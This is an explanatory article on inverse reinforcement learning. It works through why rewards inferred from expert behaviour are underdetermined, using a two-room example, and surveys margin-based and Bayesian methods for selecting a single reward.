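# Inverse reinforcement learning: why the reward is underdetermined, and how a game against adversarial rewards deals with it

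## Learning a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function, a numerical account of what an agent is trying to achieve, from the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. But people often do a task well without being able to state what they are maximising. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, choice of lane and the number of lane changes. Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, doubted that they could put weights on these, and it is easier to show someone how to drive than to specify the weights.

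Inferring a reward from a demonstration is difficult because many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere. Some researchers add a rule for selecting one of these rewards. Others turn the task into a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner picks a way of behaving, the adversary picks the reward under which the learner does worst relative to the expert, and the learner tries to do as well as the expert whatever reward the adversary picks.

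### Acting for reward over time

Most work in the field describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s′|s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1;
- a reward function f(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.

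"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the pieces with one car merging in front of or behind another on a freeway. The actions include braking and gentle acceleration. A hand-written reward might give +1 for an action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together and −1 for one that makes them differ more. That reward leaves out the distance between the cars, so a designer would have to keep tuning it.

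A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of the policy under reward f is the expected discounted total along the way:

J(π, f) = E[ f(s₀, a₀) + γ f(s₁, a₁) + γ² f(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35 percent of the weight of the same reward now. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the return stays finite even when the process never stops. One can also read γ as a survival probability, because the return is the same as if the process ended with probability 1 − γ after every step and all rewards before then counted in full.

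A policy is optimal for f if no other policy has a higher return. To find one, it helps to ask how much an agent can still collect from a given state onwards. Call this the value V(s). It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the sum runs over the possible next states s′:

V(s) = maxₐ [ f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′) ]

The highest total reward achievable from a state is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A policy that chooses a best action in every state is optimal. When several actions tie for best, any random mixture of them is also optimal, so a reward may determine behaviour only partly or not at all.

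The word "optimal" has two senses. In the weaker sense, a policy is optimal if it has the highest return from the starting states, even if it would choose poor actions in states it never reaches. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, use the stricter sense, which requires the policy to achieve the best value from every state. The two senses agree whenever the policy visits every state that offers a choice of actions.

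### Counting visits

The return has a second form, and most of the game-theoretic work relies on it. Instead of adding up rewards step by step, count how often the policy visits each state-action pair, and give a visit at step t the weight γᵗ. The expected count is the occupancy measure d_π(s, a). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as the inner product of this measure with the reward:

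J(π, f) = Σ d_π(s, a) f(s, a)

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. The entries of d_π add up to 1/(1 − γ), so to 10 when γ = 0.9. Some authors multiply the whole measure by 1 − γ to make it a probability distribution, which changes nothing of substance.

A table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure if and only if, for each state, the discounted visits to it equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted flow into it from all states, itself included. The corresponding policy chooses each action in a state with probability equal to the visits to that action divided by the total visits to the state. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the result as a theorem from Martin Puterman's textbook, with the proviso that the policy may do anything in states with no visits.

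So one can search over occupancy measures instead of policies. This helps because the balance conditions are linear equations. For a finite MDP they define a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The return J is linear in the visits when the reward is fixed, and linear in the reward when the visits are fixed. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward.

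### The inverse problem

Russell posed the inverse problem in a three-page conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). In the wording that Choi and Kim reproduce, the task is to "determine the reward function that the agent is optimizing", given measurements of the agent's behaviour "over time, in a variety of circumstances", measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body.

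Two years later Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard mathematical form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The observer, called the learner, knows the whole MDP except the reward. It also knows the policy π_E of an agent that behaves optimally, called the expert. The learner has to find a reward function under which π_E is optimal. Any such function is called a feasible reward.

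The formal version is narrower than Russell's. It covers a single environment rather than a variety of circumstances, and it omits sensory measurements because an agent in an MDP sees the true state. Choi and Kim wrote their paper to bring partial observation back in. Russell asked for *the* reward function that the agent is optimising, whereas Ng and Russell began by characterising the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They treated the size of that set as a key issue in every version of the problem they studied.

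In practice, the learner rarely has the expert's policy, only recordings of the expert's behaviour. Arora and Doshi therefore also define the problem for a finite set of trajectories, where the goal is to find the reward that "best explains" them. What counts as the best explanation depends on the method.

All of these statements assume that the expert is acting to collect the reward. This is an odd way to communicate many human preferences. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of a person who wants coffee at eight every morning. Saying so takes a few seconds, while demonstrating it means getting up and making the coffee several days in a row.

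### Two purposes

Ng and Russell gave two uses for the inferred reward: to find out what a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising, and to acquire skilled behaviour from a demonstrator. These are easy to confuse, since a learner that knew the reward exactly could use ordinary reinforcement learning to compute an optimal policy. But a learner may behave just as well as the expert and still have the reward quite wrong.

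Economists mostly have the first purpose. Their parallel field, dynamic discrete choice, infers preferences from sequences of choices, and Rawat and Rust survey it together with inverse reinforcement learning. One of their cases is Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had hardly varied, past data could not show directly what a lower one would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. The preferences themselves have to be right for this purpose, because a reward that reproduced behaviour under the old tax but misrepresented the owners' preferences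 could give a wrong forecast for the new one.

Robotics mostly has the second purpose. In a well-known early application, which Arora and Doshi describe, researchers used recordings of an expert helicopter operator to learn a reward over 24 features of the flight, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on that reward to perform advanced manoeuvres. They judged the result by whether the helicopter flew well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of has a similar purpose. Google researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps, and the routes computed from it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The reward can help travellers find better routes without anyone knowing whether it matches what other travellers actually value.

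The purposes call for different measures of success. The natural measure for the first is how close the inferred reward is to the true one. For the second, it is the imitation gap, J(π_E, r) − J(π, r), where r is the true reward and π the learner's policy. This is how much less return the learner gets than the expert. Arora and Doshi reject the distance between rewards as a measure, because rewards that differ only in scale lead to the same optimal behaviour. They also reject counting the states in which the two policies differ, since a single wrong action at a crucial moment can ruin the task. They settle on the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one, both computed with the true reward. This is in effect a measure for the second purpose, and a learner could score perfectly on it with a reward unlike the expert's. Researchers can compute it only in test problems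 where they chose the reward themselves, because it requires the true reward.

Abbeel and Ng said that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but they proved that its policy still performs nearly as well as the expert's under that reward, provided the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

### Why not just copy the expert?

If good behaviour is the only goal, one can skip the reward and use behavioural cloning, which records the actions an expert takes in different states and trains a model by supervised learning to predict the action from the state. Most early work on learning from demonstration did this, as Abbeel and Ng acknowledged. They objected that on a highway "the pattern of traffic encountered is different each time", so retracing the expert's path would not work. This objection applies more to replaying a trajectory than to learning a map from states to actions,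 which can respond to traffic. But the model has no examples to learn from in states that the expert never visited. In Abbeel and Ng's experiments on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the simplest copying method repeated the expert's action in any cell where the expert had been observed, and moved at random in all the others. Small copying errors can also lead a learner into unfamiliar states, where it makes further errors.

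The other argument is that rewards transfer better than policies. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, point out that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies and can be used to compute a new policy. Abbeel and Ng called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", though they described this as a presupposition of reinforcement learning, not a finding. It holds for the true reward, but may not hold for a reward that merely fits the expert's behaviour in one environment.

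### Two rooms

We can work through all of this by hand with a very small example. An agent starts in a corridor with two doors. One action takes it to room A and the other takes it to room B. The only action in each room is to stay there. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. The reward depends only on where the agent is, so it consists of three numbers: r(corridor), r(A) and r(B). The expert always goes to B.

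The expert spends step 0 in the corridor, with weight 1, and every later step in B, with weights 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. Room B therefore receives

0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

discounted visits. The expert's occupancy measure is 1 for the corridor, 0 for A and 9 for B, which adds up to 10 as it should. Multiplying visits by rewards gives the return:

J(π_E, r) = r(corridor) + 9·r(B)

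The Bellman equation gives the same result. An agent in B collects r(B) now and is in the same position one step later, so V(B) = r(B) + 0.9·V(B), which gives V(B) = 10·r(B). B is one step away from the corridor, so going there is worth 0.9 × 10·r(B) = 9·r(B).

A learner has only one decision to make, so a single number describes its policy: the probability p of taking the door to B. Its discounted visits are 1 to the corridor, 9(1 − p) to A and 9p to B, and its return is

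J(π, r) = r(corridor) + 9(1 − p)·r(A) + 9p·r(B)

The expert is the case p = 1.

Copying works perfectly here. One recording shows everything the expert does, so more recordings would add nothing. But suppose the door to B is now blocked, and the agent must choose between entering A and staying in the corridor. The copied policy doesn't cover this choice, whereas a learner with the values of r(A) and r(corridor) could compare them and decide. The only evidence about the rewards is that the expert went to B when both doors were open, so the learner must work out which values of r(corridor), r(A) and r(B) explain that choice.

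## The many rewards under which one expert is optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell give an exact test of whether a reward explains an expert's behaviour. Their theorem applies to finite MDPs in which the reward depends only on the state and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. It follows from the Bellman equations in a few lines, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) gives the full derivation.

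Call the expert's action a1 in every state. Action labels are arbitrary, so one can relabel them state by state until this is true. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities for action a, in which row s lists the chances of each next state after taking a in s. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state, and let V be the list of values that an agent gets by following the expert from each state. With the expert's action in place of the best one, the Bellman equation becomes:

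V = R + γ P_a1 V

Collecting the V terms gives (I − γP_a1)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R

The inverse always exists when γ is below 1.

The expert is optimal if no other action beats a1 in any state. Compare taking a1 now with taking some other action a once and then going back to the expert's policy. The agent collects the same R(s) either way, so only the next state matters, and the requirement is P_a1 V ≥ P_a V in every state. It is enough to check single departures like this. If none of them pays, V satisfies the Bellman equation for the optimal value, and that equation has only one solution. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition, which must hold for every action a other than a1:

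(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The condition is easiest to read from right to left. R holds the rewards. The inverse equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an expert who starts in s. Multiplying the inverse by R therefore gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. The first factor then subtracts the expected value of the next state under a from the expected value under a1. The result has one entry per state, and no entry may be negative.

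A reward is feasible exactly when it passes this test.

### A cone of solutions

The condition is a set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each state and each alternative action. One of Zhu and colleagues' examples is a grid of 256 cells with five actions, which gives 1,024 inequalities for 256 unknowns. Even this many inequalities don't determine the rewards, because each one only rules out the rewards on one side of a plane through the origin. If R satisfies the inequalities, so does every positive multiple of R, and if two rewards satisfy them, so does their sum. The feasible rewards therefore form a convex cone.

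The cone always contains zero, since both sides of every inequality are then 0. It also contains every constant reward, because an agent that gets reward c in every state collects c/(1 − γ) whatever it does. The rows of P_a1 and P_a each add up to 1, so both tables leave a constant list unchanged, and their difference maps it to zero. Since c can be positive or negative, adding any constant to a feasible reward gives another feasible reward.

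Because some reward always passes the test, the test can never show that an expert has no goal or that its goal keeps changing. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a snake on a grid chasing a target that jumps to a new cell whenever the snake reaches it. The snake's moves are sensible for each target in turn but contradict one another as a single policy, and an algorithm that looks for one reward to explain them all is likely to return a reward of zero.

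### The two rooms

In the example of the corridor, the expert's action a1 leads to B and the alternative leads to A. In the rooms there is no choice, so only the corridor's inequality matters. With the states in the order corridor, A, B, the corridor's row of P_a1 − P_a is (0, −1, 1), and the values under the expert's policy are r(corridor) + 9r(B), 10r(A) and 10r(B). Multiplying them out gives

10·r(B) − 10·r(A) ≥ 0

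or simply r(B) ≥ r(A). The reward in the corridor has dropped out. Swapping r(A) and r(B) turns any reward that fails into one that passes, so half of all rewards are feasible.

Here are six of them. The last column returns to the case where the door to B is blocked.

| r(corridor), r(A), r(B) | Return from going to B | Return from going to A | Best choice if B is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 9 | 0 | either |
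| 0, −1, 0 | 0 | −9 | stay in the corridor |
| 5, 0, 1 | 14 | 5 | stay in the corridor |
| −5, −2, −1 | −14 | −23 | enter A |
| 0, 2, 3 | 27 | 18 | enter A |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | either |

The first reward is positive at B. The second is zero at B and negative at A. The third is highest in the corridor, which the agent leaves only because it has to. The fourth is negative everywhere. In the first five rows, going to B is better than going to A by exactly 9, so even the size of the expert's advantage doesn't distinguish these rewards.

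Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, describes the condition as a linear programme with no objective function, so the constraints define a region but don't select a point in it. Ng and Russell supplied an objective that selects one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to one.

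### Where the ambiguity comes from

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) sorts the causes of this ambiguity into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability covers constant rewards, which fit any behaviour, and arithmetic changes such as rescaling, which alter the numbers without altering any decision. Experimental unidentifiability covers rewards that really differ but happen to produce the same behaviour in the environment where the expert was observed. Amin and Singh consider only rewards on states, so they don't list potential shaping separately, since it generally attaches rewards to transitions. Shaping is therefore a fourth source of ambiguity, alongside constant rewards, arithmetic changes and experimental unidentifiability.

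Degenerate rewards make every policy optimal, including the expert's. Skalse and Abate call them "trivial", while Ng and Russell used "degeneracy" more broadly, for the existence of a large feasible set. Constant rewards, including zero, are the obvious cases, but a degenerate reward need not be constant. In the two rooms, the reward (7, 3, 3) gives a return of 7 + 27 = 34 through either door. Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can rule out the zero reward. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise an agent with zero reward would also have to make mistakes about other agents, because an agent with no preferences may act exactly like one that has them. They therefore do not require an algorithm to be correct when the true reward is constant.

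Multiplying the reward (0, 0, 1) by 100 gives (0, 0, 100). The expert's return goes from 9 to 900 and the return from going to A stays at 0, so the choice is the same. A negative factor would reverse the choice. Amin and Singh compare this rescaling to counting money in dollars or cents, and prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment with the same states. They remove this freedom by subtracting the smallest reward and dividing by the range, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The scale matters only if someone adds the inferred reward to another quantity, such as the cost of fuel.

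Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Take Φ(B) = 1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. Entering B from the corridor now brings an extra 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, and each further step in B brings 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Those further steps have a total weight of 9, so they cost 0.9 and cancel the bonus exactly. An agent that goes to A gets no bonus and pays no cost. The same cancellation happens in general. When one adds up the extra rewards along a trajectory with their discounts, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, and only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

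Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this and a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Apart from positive linear transformations, shaping is the only change to a reward that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further knowledge of the MDP.

Shaping also accounts for the constant rewards. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds −9 + 10 = 1 to each step. Every degenerate reward f is a shaped version of the zero reward. Since all actions are optimal in all states under f, the Bellman equation holds for each action separately, so f(s, a) equals V(s) minus the discounted expected value of the next state. Shaping the zero reward with Φ = −V adds the same amount.

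The remaining source of ambiguity is the reward in places the expert avoids. Going to B shows that A is no better than B, but not how much worse it is. With only two rooms, this ambiguity cannot be separated from rescaling, because there is only one gap to compare, and lowering r(A) from 0 to −1000 while r(B) stays at 1 just multiplies it by 1001. Adding a door to a third room, C, separates them. Let r(B) = 1 and r(C) = 0, and let r(A) be either 0 or −1000. The expert goes to B in both cases. Rescaling multiplies all gaps between returns by the same number and shaping leaves them unchanged, so neither can turn one of these rewards into the other. If the door to B closes, A and C are equally good under the first reward, but A is far worse than C under the second. A learner that copies the expert but walks into A one time in a hundred loses 0.09 under the first reward and about 90 under the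 second.

The rewards of places the expert visits can also be ambiguous. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a cell x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another cell y has a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. The agent's complete policy is the same in both cases, but its behaviour in mazes with different walls can reveal which is right.

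They also measured how ambiguous one maze can leave the reward. On a 10 by 10 grid, they gave one cell a reward of 10, five cells a reward of 1 and the rest 0, then computed the agent's full policy and picked a reward with a rule in the style of Ng and Russell. They tried 100 random mazes and ten settings of the rule. Even in the best case, the average error in the worst cell was more than 5, half of the largest reward.

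### More data from the same environment

If the expert is exactly optimal, all four sources of ambiguity remain even with unlimited data from one environment. Recordings can at most reveal the expert's policy, and Ng and Russell's condition already assumes that the learner knows the whole policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward is not identifiable "even under the presence of perfect information about optimal behavior". More recordings reduce the learner's uncertainty about what the expert does, which is a separate problem. In practice some of that uncertainty usually remains, because recordings show actions only in the states that the expert reached. Amin and Singh count a reward as consistent with a recording if some way of filling in the missing actions makes the whole policy optimal, so the set of candidate rewards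 is at least as large as when the learner knows the whole policy.

An optimal expert reveals which action is best but not by how much. An expert reveals more under entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to the return, because it then takes better actions more often but never avoids any action entirely. With a reward of zero it would choose both doors equally often, so an expert that prefers B cannot have zero reward. For this reason, *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects to the habit of citing constant rewards as proof that the problem is always hopeless. Doubling the reward would also change how often such an expert chooses B.

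Potential shaping leaves the reward ambiguous even when the expert is entropy-regularised. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that adding a potential shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the probability of choosing each action stays the same. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore produce recordings with the same distribution, and no estimation method can tell them apart, however many recordings it has. Shaping is also the only ambiguity that remains for these experts, a result Kang credits to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch.

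### Constant rewards when episodes can end early

The proof that constant rewards are degenerate relies on each row of each transition table adding up to 1, which holds because the agent always goes somewhere. If the process can stop early, some rows in the table of ordinary states add up to less than 1, and the agent receives the constant reward only for the steps it keeps going.

Suppose the process ends the moment the agent enters B, before it collects any reward there, while an agent in A stays forever. With a reward of +1 per step, going to B returns 1 for the step in the corridor and going to A returns 1 + 9 = 10, so this reward is no longer feasible for an expert that goes to B. With −1 per step, the returns are −1 and −10, so the expert's choice is the only optimal one. If every episode lasted 20 steps, or never ended, both doors would give the same return under either constant.

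We can treat an early ending as a move to an extra "absorbing" state, which the agent can never leave and where the reward is zero. A reward of +1 per step is then not constant, because it is 1 in the ordinary states and 0 in the absorbing one. If the absorbing state also had a reward of 1, the return from B would rise to 10 and the two doors would be equal again. Zero is the only constant reward that is degenerate with or without this correction.

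The effect causes problems in real algorithms. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's and its output serves as the learner's reward. One common formula for turning the output into a reward gives only positive numbers, and another gives only negative ones. The paper works through an example with two states and a goal, in which the expert walks straight to the goal and the episode ends. With the positive formula and γ = 0.99, the first step earns about 0.3, the step to the goal about 0.48, and turning back almost nothing. The direct route is then worth about 0.77, but doubling back once before reaching the goal is worth about 1.06, so the learner gets more reward by delaying. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral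 reward functions* (2020) calls this "survival bias". It calls the opposite tendency, where negative rewards push the learner to end the episode as soon as it can, "termination bias".

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the example by also learning a reward for the absorbing state instead of leaving it at zero. This fix is incomplete. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* points out that a task may have several ways to end, only some of which count as success.

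Early endings also make it hard to judge whether an algorithm has learned anything from the expert. In CartPole, a standard test task, the episode ends when a pole falls over, so any positive constant is a good reward. In MountainCar, it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any negative constant works. The documentation of imitation, an imitation-learning software library, says that an algorithm can solve both tasks by learning only the sign of the reward. It cites a test in which GAIL, the best-known adversarial imitation algorithm, reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations. By default, the library blocks training such algorithms on tasks whose episodes vary in length. That seems right, since a high score on CartPole is very weak evidence that an algorithm has inferred a reward from behaviour.

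### Swapping the doors

Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard models of how experts behave, this ambiguity does no harm as long as the learner uses the inferred reward in the environment where it was learned. Degenerate rewards have to be an exception if the expert may break ties as it likes, because a learner that optimises a reward of zero everywhere may well walk into A. But if the expert's policy is the only optimal one under the inferred reward, a learner that optimises this reward will do exactly what the expert does, and so earn the same return under the true reward, whatever that is.

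The guarantee fails when the environment changes. Put the door to A on the left and the door to B on the right, and consider two rewards:

- 1 for every step spent in B, and 0 otherwise;
- 1 for taking the right-hand door, and 0 otherwise.

The expert goes through the right-hand door into B, which is the only optimal choice under both rewards, with a return of 9 under the first and 1 under the second. If the doors are swapped so that the right-hand one leads to A, the agent should still enter B under the first reward, now by going left. Under the second it should go right, into A, where it would collect nothing under the first reward for the rest of its time. No recording from the original building could have revealed this difference to the learner, because the two rewards rank everything an agent can do there in the same way.

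The second reward is a shaped and rescaled version of the first. The first reward gives 1 per step in B. Shaping it with the potential Φ(B) = 10, and zero elsewhere, changes the reward for each step in B to 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 and the reward for moving from the corridor into B to 9. In the original building, that move is the same as taking the right-hand door, so dividing by 9 gives the second reward.

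*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains why shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged in one environment can change it in another. The shaping term depends on the next state. If a learner stores its reward as a table of states and actions, the values in the table depend on where each action led in the old environment. After the swap, the table still has the bonus on the right-hand door, although the correct shaping term for the new layout would put it on the left. A learner that had stored the bonus as "9 for entering B" would correctly go left. So whether a feasible reward transfers can depend on which quantities the learner used to express it.

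Every expert in every environment has a reward of the unsafe kind, which gives 1 for any action the expert would take and 0 for any other. The expert earns the maximum at every step, so the reward is feasible. But it only restates the expert's policy, so in a new environment it fails wherever that policy would.

Transport planners face a practical version of the swapped doors when they use recordings of drivers' current routes to predict how drivers will respond to a new toll or a closed road. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward which reproduces current routes need not give a credible forecast for either change. A flexible reward can reflect things other than preferences, such as congestion or unavailable routes, so a road that drivers could not use may look like one they dislike. Their review of the field found that evidence from actual interventions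 and from transfer between road networks is still limited.

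## Rules that select one reward

An agent acting in a new building, or a planner forecasting the effect of a toll, needs one reward, but a cone of rewards satisfies Ng and Russell's condition. The oldest solution is to keep the condition and add a criterion for choosing one reward from the cone. The criterion has to exclude the zero reward and settle what the expert's behaviour leaves open, such as how bad room A is. Those parts of the reward therefore come from the criterion rather than the expert.

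### The largest margin

Ng and Russell's own criterion combines two preferences, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes in plain words. The reward should clearly separate the expert's action from the next-best one, and it should be simple, with non-zero values in only a few states. Write m_a(s) for the left side of Ng and Russell's condition in state s, which is the margin by which the expert's action beats action a there. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the resulting linear programme:

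maximise Σₛ minₐ m_a(s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to m_a(s) ≥ 0 and |R(s)| ≤ Rmax for every state s and every action a other than a1

The minimum picks out the next-best action in each state. The designer chooses the penalty λ and the bound Rmax. Without the bound, multiplying the reward by a larger and larger constant would increase the margins without limit.

The zero reward scores 0, so it is not optimal whenever some feasible reward has a total margin greater than λ times its size. Doubling a reward doubles both terms of the objective, so apart from exact ties, the programme returns either zero or a reward whose largest entry is Rmax. The scale of a nonzero answer therefore depends only on the designer's choice of Rmax.

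In the two rooms, the objective is

10·r(B) − 10·r(A) − λ(|r(corridor)| + |r(A)| + |r(B)|)

Each unit of reward at B adds 10 to the objective and subtracts λ, and so does each unit of punishment at A. For any positive λ below 10, the solution is r(B) = Rmax, r(A) = −Rmax and r(corridor) = 0. For λ above 10, the solution is again zero reward everywhere. If the expert's true reward is (0, 0, 1), the programme still assigns A a punishment as large as B's reward. An agent that plans with this reward will therefore stay in the corridor when the door to B is blocked, though the expert's behaviour gives no support for that choice.

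Adding a third room, C, shows how much the result depends on λ. The expert again goes to B, and the margin is now 10·r(B) minus 10 times the larger of r(A) and r(C). Lowering r(A) alone doesn't increase the margin, because C is then the next-best choice. Lowering both by 1 increases the margin by 10 and the penalty by 2λ. With λ below 5, A and C both get −Rmax. Between 5 and 10, only B has a non-zero reward. So if B is blocked, an agent avoids the other rooms at λ = 4 but is indifferent between them and the corridor at λ = 6, although the expert did the same thing in both cases. Parr uses a version that adds up the margins over all the other actions instead of taking the smallest, which moves the two thresholds to 10 and 20. Neither version can make A worse than C, so neither would detect a reward of −1000 at A.

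Komanduru and Honorio changed the programme to exclude the zero reward. They minimise the sum of absolute rewards while requiring every margin to be at least 1, where the choice of 1 only sets the scale. In the two rooms, this requirement becomes r(B) − r(A) ≥ 0.1. The rewards (0, 0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1, 0) both satisfy it with the smallest possible sum, as does any weighted average of the two, so the programme still doesn't select one reward.

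They also proved a guarantee for a learner that has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. With n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough for the selected reward to be feasible in the true environment with high probability. This requires that some reward makes the expert's action strictly better than every alternative in every state, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the best achievable margin. The guarantee covers only feasibility and doesn't bring the selected reward any closer to the expert's.

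### Larger margins over worse policies

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, made the required margin depend on how much a policy differs from the expert's. The reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w. A loss L(π) charges a policy for each visit to a state-action pair that the designer regards as a departure from the demonstration. In route planning, the natural loss is the number of cells that the planner visits and the teacher did not. For a single demonstration, the problem is:

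minimise ½‖w‖² + Cζ

subject to J(π_E, w) + ζ ≥ J(π, w) + L(π) for every policy π

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The slack ζ is the amount by which the expert falls short of the required margin, and C is the penalty per unit of slack.

The constraint allows the zero reward, but all returns are then 0, so the penalized slack has to cover the largest loss of any policy. Suppose the loss in the two rooms is 1 for each discounted visit to A, for a total of 9 if the agent goes there. Without slack, the constraint is r(B) − r(A) ≥ 1, and the smallest sum of squares that satisfies it has r(A) = −0.5, r(B) = 0.5 and nothing in the corridor. The loss now sets the scale, so a loss of 2 per visit would double both rewards. If C is below 1/18, allowing some slack lowers the objective, and the rewards shrink to −9C and 9C. They reach zero only when C does. Squaring the weights breaks the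 tie that absolute values left open, but always by splitting the difference evenly.

The margin requirement applies to a huge number of policies, and Ratliff and colleagues handle them all with one call to a planner. They add the loss to the reward, which gives an ordinary planning problem in which departures from the demonstration earn a bonus. The planner finds the best route in this problem. The algorithm then raises the weights of features that the expert's route has more of than the planner's route, and lowers the others. If the expert's route scores highest even when other routes get the bonus, it beats them by the required margin.

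The experiments tested the method on route planning for outdoor robots. Using features from a satellite image, the algorithm learned one reward from an example route that stayed on a road and another from a route that kept to the trees. On a different part of the map, the first reward produced routes that followed roads, and the second produced routes that stayed hidden. Another experiment, on laser data from a helicopter, compared the method with a classifier trained to predict the expert's next step. The classifier predicted about 70 to 85 percent of steps correctly, but its routes still matched the demonstrations poorly.

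The slack also lets the method handle an imperfect expert. If the expert goes to A 10 percent of the time, a policy that always goes to B earns more than the expert under any reward that favours B, so no reward can meet the constraints without slack. With C = 1, the solution is again r(A) = −0.5 and r(B) = 0.5, with a slack of 0.9. If the expert goes to A 40 percent of the time, the reward is the same and the slack is 3.6. The method treats both experts as trying to go to B and sometimes failing. But an expert who goes to B only 60 percent of the time may care less about the difference between the rooms, and the reward does not reflect this.

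### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), argued that there is too little information in a typical problem to justify a single answer. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that describes what the learner believes before seeing the expert, and update it with the recorded actions. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of an action as

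P(a | s, f) = exp(α Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q\*(s, b))

where Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards under reward f. The number α expresses confidence in the expert. At α = 0 the expert acts at random, and as α grows it makes fewer mistakes. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a reward after seeing the data, called the posterior, is proportional to its prior probability times the probabilities of all the recorded actions.

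Under the zero reward, the expert in the corridor chooses each door with probability ½. If ten recordings all show it going to B, their probability is 1/1024 under the zero reward and near 1 under a reward with a large enough gap between the rooms. So the recordings never rule out the zero reward, but each one reduces its weight.

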